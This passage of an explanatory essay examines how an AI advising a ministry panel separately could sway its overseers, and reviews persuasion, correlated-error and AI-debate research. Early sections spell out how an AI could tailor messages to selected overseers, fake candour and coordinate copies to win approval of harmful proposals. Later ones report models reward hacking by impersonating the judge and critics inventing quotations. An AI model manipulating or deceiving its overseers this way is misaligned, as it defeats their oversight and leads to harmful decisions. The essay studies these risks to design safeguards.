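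The rule about accidental contact resembles sharing transcripts, but it relies on an opposing party with a reason to look for flaws. The ministry's panel has no such party, so disclosure would help only if the overseers or someone the ministry appointed examined what the AI had said.

California's Ralph M. Brown Act, which covers local bodies such as city councils, restricts how verdicts spread among members. It prohibits a majority of members from using a series of communications outside an authorised meeting, "directly or through intermediaries", to discuss, deliberate or act on the body's business. Officials may still brief members one at a time to answer questions or provide information, but they may not pass on any other member's comments or position. The Act's main purpose is to keep public decisions in public, not to keep members' errors independent, but its distinction between providing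 information and passing on members' views is useful for a panel that consults an AI.

An AI that meets all eleven overseers is well placed to act as an intermediary. It could tell the eighth overseer that the first seven have already agreed, whether or not they have. The overseers would then be influenced by one another's real or invented views without ever having met. A ministry that borrowed from both sets of rules would forbid the AI to discuss other overseers' views and would keep a record of everything it told each of them. The Brown Act alone would not prevent tailoring, because it allows separate briefings and doesn't require them to match.

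### How well do these models fit a real AI?

All of these results are theoretical, and some of their assumptions make the AI look weaker than it might be. The overseers are assumed to know how often the AI misleads them and to calculate perfectly how much evidence each message provides. Real overseers would have to guess, and if they trusted the AI too much, a simple public falsehood would be enough to get bad proposals approved. The figures of 60 and 75 per cent show what a sender can achieve with a committee that makes no reasoning errors.

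Other assumptions make the AI look stronger. In the example, the government has to keep to its policy even though this means losing on 25 of the 100 proposals. If it could change its mind after learning that a ban was harmful, it would always send enough "yes" messages to win, and the members would stop believing them. An AI that behaves in much the same way across many decisions might have something like a fixed policy, which overseers could learn from its record, but an AI that nobody has worked with before would have no such record.

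But tailoring can work without any commitment. Salcedo (2019), in *Persuading part of an audience*, considers a politician who knows the truth, can say anything to anyone and needs only a majority. In the ministry, an AI using this scheme would tell all eleven overseers that a proposal is acceptable when it is. When it isn't, the AI would pick six overseers at random and tell only those six that it is. If the overseers initially think there is a 40 per cent chance that the proposal is acceptable, those who hear the favourable message should raise that to 55 per cent, because they were more likely to hear it if it was true. Every proposal passes, so the AI has no reason to depart from the scheme.

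An AI that can't commit itself would persuade nobody with a public message, because the overseers would know that it would recommend approval in every case. Salcedo finds that telling each person something different doesn't help such a sender if it needs to persuade its whole audience, so a unanimity rule is an even stronger defence against this kind of AI than against one that can commit itself.

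The schemes also require the AI to tell some overseers that a proposal is bad, or at least not recommend it to them, so that its recommendations to the others remain believable. An AI that argues for approval in every session isn't following any of these schemes. It is easier to imagine a subtler version, in which the AI admits serious drawbacks to a few overseers whom it doesn't need, or who would have found the drawbacks anyway, and so gains a reputation for candour. It could give the rest different selections of true facts, chosen to suit each person's concerns. Comparing transcripts would then reveal omissions instead of contradictions, and somebody would have to judge whether the omissions mattered.

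Finally, the AI needs a single plan for all the sessions. It has to know whether the proposal is bad, which overseers it is misleading this time and how many votes it needs. The ministry can make this harder by running each session with a separate copy of the AI that has no access to the others and doesn't know who else is on the panel. If the copies can't coordinate, their messages are at best independent given the truth, and in the example a panel of eleven then approves 31 per cent of harmful proposals instead of 79 per cent. Isolation may not be enough for a capable system, because copies of the same model might choose the same targets without communicating if each applied the same rule to its own overseer's name and the text of the proposal. Withholding the names would make that harder, but the copies may still all make the same misleading argument because they are the same model.

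## What do experiments show about people who consult the same AI?

The examples so far used imaginary panels and invented figures for how often a misleading case persuades an overseer. Experiments with real people can supply better figures, but they measure three things that are easy to confuse. Some test whether an AI can change people's minds. Others test whether people's answers become more alike after they use the same AI. Only a few measure correlated errors, by testing whether people who used the same AI then make mistakes on the same questions.

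An AI could change people's minds and make their answers more alike without making their errors more correlated. If it talked all eleven of the ministry's overseers out of a misconception they shared, their answers would become more alike and the panel would become more accurate.

### How far can an AI shift people's opinions?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted ratings by about 12 points compared with a control group. A month after conversations with an earlier version, between 36 and 42 per cent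 of the effect remained.

Of the eight strategies tested, offering a lot of facts and evidence worked best. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average. An AI may therefore gain little by adapting its arguments to each overseer's politics or background, although the schemes for tailored messages work differently, by choosing which overseers to mislead. If the most persuasive approach is to give everyone the same impressive facts, overseers who meet the AI separately will probably hear much the same case.

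Some of those facts will be wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on providing information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But telling another model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled people. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare for about eight hours each. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI by about 13. Among people who had initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on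 the group.

The AI's advantage seems to come from writing faster and at greater length. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had received another eight hours of coaching. A ministry could impose a similar limit on its own AI. Choosing overseers who are harder to persuade looks less promising, because the AI had a significant advantage in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups.

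### Moral judgments

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, studied moral advice using the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it whether the sacrifice would be right, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of its answers, chosen at random, and analysed the responses of the 767 who could later identify both the advice and the adviser.

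People's verdicts followed the advice. In the version where someone has to push a stranger off a bridge, the advice reversed the majority's verdict. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. 80 per cent of people said they would have given the same verdict without the advice.

The experiment by Krügel and his colleagues allows an inference about correlated errors, though it wasn't designed to measure them. They assigned the advice at random, so the two groups should have started with similar values. If there is a right answer about pushing the stranger, the majority in one group got it wrong, and the advice caused the groups to differ. The same kind of argument can therefore lead a large group of people who read it separately to the wrong moral verdict, at least on one artificial question.

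*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), by the same team, found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people even when it came without an argument. This looks more like blind deference than persuasion, which is a problem for a panel whose members consult the same AI. The advice can also change for everyone at once. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that between one version of ChatGPT and the next, its advice on two famous dilemmas moved towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being.

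Conversations can shift moral views too. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues had 124 people discuss twenty dilemmas with GPT-4o. The researchers had programmed it to reason from fixed moral rules with about half of them and from consequences with the rest. Each person then judged every dilemma alone. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they leaned towards rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they leaned towards consequences. Two weeks later, with no further contact, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), between 32 and 37 per cent of participants reversed their verdict on a trolley dilemma after reading an AI's counterarguments.

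Lyu and colleagues arranged conversations much like the ministry's. Everyone discussed the same moral dilemmas privately with the same AI and then judged alone. But the dilemmas had no agreed answers, and the researchers compared average moral leanings instead of checking whether different people made errors on the same dilemmas.

### What would persuasion of this strength do to a panel?

Suppose that each of the eleven overseers would be right 70 per cent of the time without the AI, and that the AI lowers this by 13 percentage points when it argues for a wrong answer. That is roughly the average shift in the 2026 persuasion study, although treating points on an opinion scale as votes is crude and gives only an idea of the size. Each overseer is then right 57 per cent of the time, and the majority is right 68 per cent of the time instead of 92 per cent. A larger panel could make up for this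 loss, because each member is still more likely to be right than wrong.

The same study also supports a much worse estimate. If the AI converts 48 per cent of the overseers who would have been right, the same share as it converted among people who opposed its position, each overseer is right only 0.70 × 0.52 = 36 per cent of the time. The majority is then right 17 per cent of the time, and adding more overseers lowers that percentage.

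The estimates differ because the average shift includes people who already agreed and had little room to move, while a small change can turn a mildly opposed person into a supporter. Some mildly opposed people might also have changed sides without hearing any argument. Which estimate better predicts an overseer's vote depends on how firmly overseers hold their views and whether people resist an argument more when its conclusion is false. Experiments on political opinions can't show whether people resist false conclusions more, because nobody has marked the answers right or wrong.

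### Do people's answers become more alike?

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, studied "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that an AI doesn't. People who received AI advice became more accurate and gave more similar answers, but they lost some of this knowledge. When the researchers used the experimental data to simulate groups, groups of people who had received advice were far less effective than groups of people who had not. Similar answers were harmful here because people had become less able to be right where the AI was wrong. Personalising the advice helped both individuals and groups. Unlike a manipulative sender's tailoring, this kind aims to keep people's judgments different.

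Similarity is less clearly harmful in creative work. *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, a review of experiments, found that people who create with AI produce more similar work, especially when the task limits what they can write about. But a story or a slogan isn't right or wrong, so these results can't show whether people's errors became correlated.

A blog post, *We're All Wrong in the Same Places*, describes a 2026 paper that calls the problem "invisible groupthink". When everyone on a team asks the same AI, they can converge without anyone pushing a view or feeling pressure to keep quiet, so the usual warning signs are missing. This fits the ministry's situation well, but it doesn't show how often such a team converges on a wrong answer.

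People also make one another's answers more alike. The best-known experiment on this is by Lorenz and colleagues, in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, people who see others' estimates usually move towards the most common ones. If the group was already biased, its estimates bunch more tightly around the wrong value, and its members may mistake this for agreement on the correct value. But social influence isn't always harmful. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that its effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed and how centralised the group's network is.

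### Are people wrong on the same questions?

People's errors overlap even without AI, because some questions are hard for everyone. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured this overlap in three large collections of human judgments. When people judged emotions in video clips or forecast world events, three people were all wrong on the same question 2.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. When people labelled small pictures, the figure was 39, presumably because a few of the pictures confused almost everyone.

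In the forecasting data, forecasters on the same team could see one another's forecasts, and two teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training showed no such increase. Forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random, so seeing one another's forecasts may not have caused the increase. It is still a useful benchmark for an AI that gives every overseer the same information.

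The study closest to AI oversight is Shi, Christ and colleagues' *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception by an AI or recognising that an AI agent's plan was unsafe. A committee of three people judged each question separately, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Some people worked without AI help. Others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale, or worked through the question in parts that Gemini had mostly filled in.

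Overall accuracy hardly changed. Committees were right 62.5 per cent of the time without help, 61.7 per cent with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5 per cent with Gemini's. But AI help lowered their accuracy from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, and from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent on those that Gemini got wrong. Gains on the questions that the models got right hid these losses in the overall figures. For a committee of three, this means that members were more often wrong together on the questions that the AI also got wrong.

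Showing people alternatives did not prevent this. In some cases Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right. People who picked one of the suggestions in these cases chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time on questions about lying and 16 per cent on questions about values, though the AI did not tell them which answer it preferred. Shi and colleagues caution that they were comparing conditions and can't be sure the assistance caused the differences. The AI was trying to help, so the study doesn't show what happens when an AI tries to win approval.

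In contrast, the cancer diagnosis experiments in *Tool and Trainer?*, which did assign people to conditions at random, found that AI help during the task made people's errors less correlated.

Two features of the experiment help explain the difference. The trainees could see the whole scan, and when the AI was wrong, they rejected its diagnosis two thirds of the time. The AI was also right on 25 of the 30 scans, so the results mostly show how committees perform when the AI is right. Five wrong diagnoses are too few to show how often an AI's errors spread through a committee.

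One group of trainees had AI help only while they were learning, and then diagnosed the scans alone. They became more accurate than trainees who had never used the AI, but gained less from voting in committees of three. Majority voting gave them about a quarter of the improvement over individuals that it would have given if their errors had been independent, compared with about a third for the trainees without AI. Learning from the same AI seems to have made their errors slightly more correlated. In a second experiment, however, trainees who used the AI for the first fifteen scans made less correlated errors on the next fifteen, which they diagnosed alone.

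Results from a legal setting are fairly reassuring. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a claim. They followed some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes.

### Have AI errors spread to skilled forecasters?

Researchers in these experiments gave people an AI to use, whereas Spiro looked for the same effect among Metaculus forecasters who could choose whether to consult one. The errors of the three AI models in Spiro's study had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites earlier work in which the correlation for human forecasters was typically 0.1 to 0.3.

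Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after the start of February 2023. The forecasts tended to move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But a crowd moves towards the truth as it learns more about a question, and the models' answers were often close to the truth. After Spiro adjusted for this, the crowd had closed only about 2 per cent of the gap between its forecasts and the models' (95 per cent confidence interval −3 to 7 per cent).

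Spiro estimates that reliably detecting such a small effect would have taken about 500 questions. But the interval rules out a large effect, because even at its upper end the crowd would have moved less than a tenth of the way towards the models.

Spiro also compared the topics on which people and models overestimated the chance that something would happen. Before ChatGPT, the correlation between the two patterns was 0.87 across five topics. Afterwards it was −0.28, the opposite of what copying would produce. With only five topics, the change may be due to chance. Spiro thinks the models had learned human biases from their training data. If so, an AI might mislead overseers most easily by confirming mistakes they were already inclined to make.

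The null result is good evidence that having an AI available doesn't automatically make a skilled crowd share its mistakes. It is weaker evidence about the ministry's panel, because these forecasters were more accurate than the models and no AI was trying to persuade them. The second set of forecasts also dates from only a few months after ChatGPT's launch, and Spiro had no record of who had used an AI. The AI forecasts came from later models, so they may differ from anything people could have consulted at the time.

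### The missing experiment

The table compares the studies that involve an AI with what the ministry would need to know.

| Study | What the AI did | Right answers known? | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | Argued for a position | No | Average opinions |
| Krügel and colleagues | Supplied written advice | No | Share of people giving each verdict |
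| Lyu and colleagues | Argued from a moral principle | No | Average moral leanings |
| Fügener and colleagues | Gave advice | Yes | Individuals and simulated groups |
| *Tool and Trainer?* | Estimated the chance of cancer | Yes | Committees of three |
| Shi and colleagues | Suggested answers | Yes | Committees of three |
| Spiro | Was available to consult | Yes | A crowd's forecasts and the AI's |

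None of these studies measures how strongly errors correlate among people whom the same AI has persuaded separately, on moral or other questions. The persuasion experiments used questions without right answers, and in the studies whose questions had right answers, the AI wasn't arguing for a side.

An experiment could combine the two. Researchers would collect proposals whose merits they already knew, some with a hidden flaw, such as omitted evidence of a failed campaign. An AI would argue for approving every proposal in private conversations with each of a panel's eleven members, who would then vote without conferring. Other panels would judge the same proposals without the AI, because people's errors overlap to some extent anyway. The researchers would compare each majority's accuracy with the accuracy that independent errors would produce. They would also record the full vote counts, not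 just the correlations between pairs of overseers.

The number of proposals would matter more than the number of people, because having more people hear the same misleading case still tests only one case. The researchers would need roughly 100 flawed proposals to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often misleading cases win a majority. With 100 sound proposals for comparison and eleven overseers for each proposal, the experiment would require 2,200 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study included 18,978 conversations, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

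Moral questions are harder to study because researchers can't look up the answers. They could instead give each question to two panels and have the AI argue for approval to one and against it to the other, assigning the sides at random. If a question has a single right answer and the panels reach opposite verdicts, at least one panel is wrong. The panels' average error rate is therefore at least half the rate of opposite verdicts. If they disagreed on 40 per cent of questions, they would be wrong at least 20 per cent of the time on average. Comparing them with pairs of panels that had not heard the AI would show how much of this disagreement would have happened anyway.

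This method would miss every question on which both panels were wrong. It also works less well if the right verdict depends on what each overseer would endorse on reflection, because two panels of eleven might then disagree without either being mistaken. The researchers could instead show overseers the best objections to their votes two weeks later and ask them to reconsider. But they couldn't treat those second verdicts as free of the AI's influence, since much of the shift that Lyu and colleagues measured remained after two weeks.

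## Do rival AI advocates help?

In the persuasion experiments, no second AI argued back. The ministry has also relied so far on a *single advocate*, one AI arguing for one answer, which experimental papers call consultancy. It could instead use a *debate*, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them.

Suppose one AI argues for the exaggeration and a second argues against it, and the eleven overseers each read the transcript alone before voting. They now see both sides, but their votes still all depend on the same transcript. If the second AI overlooks the flaw in the first one's argument, none of the overseers will see it pointed out. Holding a separate debate for each overseer probably wouldn't help much, because the same two AIs would tend to make the same points.

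A rival can still help by making it less likely that the case the overseers share is misleading. In the example with a ceiling of 0.9, the AI's case misled most overseers 10 per cent of the time. If a rival cut that to 2 per cent, the ceiling would rise to 0.98 and the accuracy of a panel of eleven from 0.897 to 0.970. But when a debate did mislead most overseers, they would be as likely as before to be wrong together.

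### What a rival must do to raise the ceiling

A rival can also do harm by talking overseers out of a sound proposal. The table combines the two effects. As before, each overseer is right with probability 0.8 if the case they hear is sound and 0.3 if it is misleading.

| Rival | Misleading cases it exposes | Sound cases it discredits | Debates that mislead | Panel of eleven right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
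| None | – | – | 10% | 0.897 |
| Finds most flaws, never discredits a sound case | 80% | 0% | 2% | 0.970 |
| Finds most flaws, sometimes discredits a sound case | 80% | 5% | 6.5% | 0.929 |
| Misses most flaws, sometimes discredits a sound case | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 0.875 |

The panel does worse with the last rival than with no rival. Sound cases are nine times as common as misleading ones in this example, so a rival raises the ceiling only if it is more than nine times as likely to expose a misleading case as to discredit a sound one. If half of the AI's cases were misleading, the rival would only need to be more likely to expose a misleading case than to discredit a sound one.

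A rebuttal that persuades only some of the overseers may achieve little. Like the overseers' own knowledge, it helps a large panel much more if it raises each overseer's accuracy on misleading cases above 50 per cent. If it raises each overseer's chance of rejecting a bad proposal only from 30 to 45 per cent, a panel of eleven still approves the proposal by majority vote 63 per cent of the time.

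### Why the truth might have an advantage

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, examines when a decision-maker can rely on people who have a stake in the decision. In their model, the parties can withhold facts but can't lie, because the decision-maker can check whatever they report. A sophisticated decision-maker can assume the worst about anything a party leaves out, which gives the party a reason to disclose it. A less sophisticated one may be misled by a selective account, but competition between parties can prevent this. If the disclosed facts point to the wrong decision, any party that has the missing facts and prefers the right decision will disclose them.

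A rival AI that knew about the two campaigns that backfired would have a strong incentive to mention them. The rival doesn't protect the overseers if neither AI knows about the campaigns, neither wants the overseers to know, or an AI can invent facts that the overseers can't check.

In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica added competing senders to their earlier model of persuasion. They found that competition doesn't always produce more information. But if each sender, acting alone, can reveal anything the others leave out, competition produces at least as much information as collusion would.

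A stronger result holds when one sender's gain is always the other's loss. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem by Ravindran and Cui (2022) that the receiver then learns the whole truth in every equilibrium, provided the senders have enough different messages available.

The earlier example of the car ban shows why. With a public message and no opponent, the government won approval for all 30 beneficial bans and 30 of the 70 harmful ones. If there is also an opponent who wants every ban to fail, it can make sure that no harmful ban passes by always revealing the truth. The government can likewise make sure that all 30 beneficial bans pass. Since each side can guarantee this much, neither can do better, and exactly 30 bans pass.

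Even if the senders' interests are not opposed, full disclosure can be an equilibrium, because no sender can change the mind of someone who has already learned everything from the others. But Hossain, Wang and their co-authors also found outcomes in which the senders revealed less and did better, and no sender could gain by slightly changing its strategy. Telling one AI to argue against a proposal therefore doesn't guarantee real opposition. If both AIs would benefit from the ministry's approval, the second might leave out its best objection.

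In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. A human judge picks the winning AI, which receives the reward. The proposal rests on the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A false argument may have many steps, but an opponent needs to find only one that fails, and the judge needs to check only that one. In the AI's argument about simplifying, a rival could accept every step except the last, which goes from simplifying a message to exaggerating on purpose. An overseer who would never have found that flaw alone might recognise it once the rival pointed it out.

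### Arguments that a judge cannot check

The truth loses this advantage when no single fact settles the question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debaters who state only true facts to a judge who takes each fact at face value and has patience for only a limited number. Suppose twenty equally important facts bear on the exaggeration, fourteen of them count against it, and an overseer has patience for six. If each AI presents three true facts for its own side, the overseer sees an even balance, and would see the same balance if fourteen facts counted in favour. If a single fact were decisive, such as a law against the exaggeration, the rival could win by stating it.

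A dishonest AI can also build an argument so long that its opponent can't find the faulty step in a reasonable time, even if the opponent is sure there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Newer rules for debate reduce it under certain assumptions, but *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), still lists a solution to it among the requirements for debate to work. The other requirements are good human input and some guarantee that the AIs explore enough strategies during training.

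Good human input is hard to secure because debaters can exploit a judge's weaknesses. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can target a judge's blind spots if the judge makes systematic errors. He suggests using juries, but warns that they help only if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, and that combining votes from people with the same bias can amplify it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side of a debate rhetorical devices such as jargon and padding, and the verdicts of 369 people shifted towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

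### Experiments with a single judge

Early experiments, such as those in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), let AI debaters read a passage that the judge could not see. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and it helped AI judges more when the debaters were more persuasive. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the tests to tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, with AI judges. When the judge could see all the relevant information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in the earlier experiments therefore seems to have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge didn't have. Such evidence would still be useful to the ministry, whose overseers may know little about past campaigns.

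Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a situation closer to the ministry's. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two GPT-4o debaters argued for opposite answers. In another 448, a single GPT-4o advocate argued for a randomly chosen answer. Every session lasted three rounds, and participants could question the AIs. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy with a single advocate went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

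The average for the single advocate combines two large and opposite effects, which we can separate using the paper's detailed results:

| | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single advocate argued for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Single advocate argued for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

When the single advocate was wrong, it typically made a misleading case. If eleven people had heard the same wrong advocate and then voted on its claim, the majority would have been right 19 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent if they had voted before hearing it. These figures assume that all claims were equally hard and that nothing else linked the voters' errors.

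Debate's average advantage in these results also depends on how often the single advocate is wrong. If the advocate argued for the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and people responded to it in the same way, people would be right 79 per cent of the time, more often than with debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if the advocate were right about 70 per cent of the time. But on questions that the AI gets wrong, people would be right 70 per cent of the time with debate and 37 per cent with a single advocate, as long as those questions were no harder than the rest.

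Debate was especially good at protecting people who were right to begin with. The single advocate talked people with mainstream views out of a correct answer in 22.9 per cent of sessions, compared with 8.6 per cent for debate. Among sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between the two methods was not statistically significant. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which debate also helped human judges and a single advocate did not.

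An average accuracy of 70 per cent isn't enough to predict how well a panel would do after a debate, because the panel's accuracy depends on how often a debate misleads most of its readers.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that comparisons like these can make a single advocate look weaker than it is, because it has to defend answers it would not have chosen. In their experiments, which used programming problems and logic puzzles, one AI proposed an answer it had worked out itself, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker AI, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the answer was correct.

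The critic helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, it raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points, depending on the pairing and the instructions. The judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. A rival has to improve judgments in this way to raise the maximum accuracy a panel can reach.

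In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judge checked answers much less often and summarised the critic's opinion instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest a risk for human panels. If the overseers assume that the rival has done the checking, all eleven may miss a flaw that it misses.

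Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit, and that further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The ministry might therefore gain a lot from a single written objection, which its overseers could read much faster than a long debate.

### Training AIs to argue against each other

An AI that faces the same judge many times can learn what persuades that judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics, rewarding it when a weaker Gemini model, which never changed, accepted its solutions. The stronger model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking, and its accuracy fell as its rewards rose. For example, it inserted comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge.

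The researchers then added a critic and rewarded it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when they trained the model using the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, whereas without one it fell as training continued. If the ministry used its overseers' votes to train the AI, the AI could learn to exploit their shared weaknesses in the same way, and a critic might slow this down.

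The critic also learned to exploit the judge. When the researchers didn't limit the length of its critiques, it won almost every time by writing more. They solved this with a limit of up to 150 words, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the first AI reply largely made up for the weaker judge. With the standard judge, a reply didn't help, which is consistent with what Elasky and colleagues found.

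Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it was rewarded for winning. A judge could then learn nothing from the mere existence of an objection and had to examine its content.

### Rivals with the same blind spots

In several of these experiments, one model played both sides. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o for both debaters, and Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to act as both author and critic. Debate still helped, perhaps because a model that has to attack an argument looks for flaws it would otherwise miss. But a model can't mention a fact it never learned, and it may not question an assumption it shares with its opponent. Suppose both of the ministry's AIs learned from the same studies that exaggeration does no lasting damage to public trust. The rival might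 argue at length about honesty without challenging that claim.

The ministry could choose a rival from a different company, but the two AIs may still make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they may therefore become worse at catching each other's remaining mistakes.

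In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found similar overlap among five open models. On 53 per cent of the mathematics problems that more than one model got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer. Shared knowledge did not explain all of the overlap. When the researchers showed the models random strings of characters and made them choose a letter from A to D, the models' choices still had correlations of up to 0.35.

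Pooling 125 answers from the five models did not consistently improve accuracy on other questions, such as general knowledge and forecasting. The "surprisingly popular" rule did not reliably help either. On a small set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80 per cent of the time. Groups of models rarely contain the informed minority that the rule depends on.

Errors are even more strongly correlated among copies of a single model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among judges that were all the same Qwen3 model. Eleven such judges are equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

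These studies measured the answers models gave on their own, so they don't show how often a rival asked to find flaws would miss one. They do suggest that a rival's failure to object isn't strong evidence that a proposal is sound, especially if the rival is a copy of the AI that proposed it.

### Asking several AI advisers

Instead of assigning sides, the ministry could let its overseers consult several AIs that each give their own opinion. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 348 people, 260 of whom took part in a comparison of one, three and five advisers. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered alone, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70 per cent of the time,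 and GPT-4o wrote its explanations.

Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7 per cent with three advisers and 70.6 per cent with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The three advisers had the most influence when they all agreed. The table covers cases in which a person was right at first but at least two of the advisers were wrong.

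| Task | Kept the right answer when all three advisers were wrong | Kept it when one adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser thus made people much more likely to trust their own correct judgment. If all members of a panel consult the same advisers, unanimous bad advice could make most of them wrong together. Tsuchiya and Baba chose advisers whose predictions varied. Similar language models might more often make the same mistake, leaving none to dissent. More disagreement wasn't always better, though. When five advisers split three to two, their advice didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task.

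Overseers who consult many advisers should expect them to disagree. Sasahara and colleagues compare the probability that the majority of a group of independent advisers is right with the probability that at least two advisers are on each side. Both probabilities approach 1 as the group grows. With twenty advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but there will still be at least two advisers on each side 61 per cent of the time.

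If advisers are less than 80 per cent accurate, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as more are added. This happens at fourteen advisers if each is right 70 per cent of the time, and at six if each is right 60 per cent. With n advisers of accuracy p, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(p(1 − p)))ⁿ, and the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like pⁿ. The threshold is where these rates are equal, which happens when 4(1 − p) = p, or p = 0.8.

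A narrow split is still a reason for caution. If fourteen independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 94 per cent of the time overall, but only 84.5 per cent of the time when they split eight to six.

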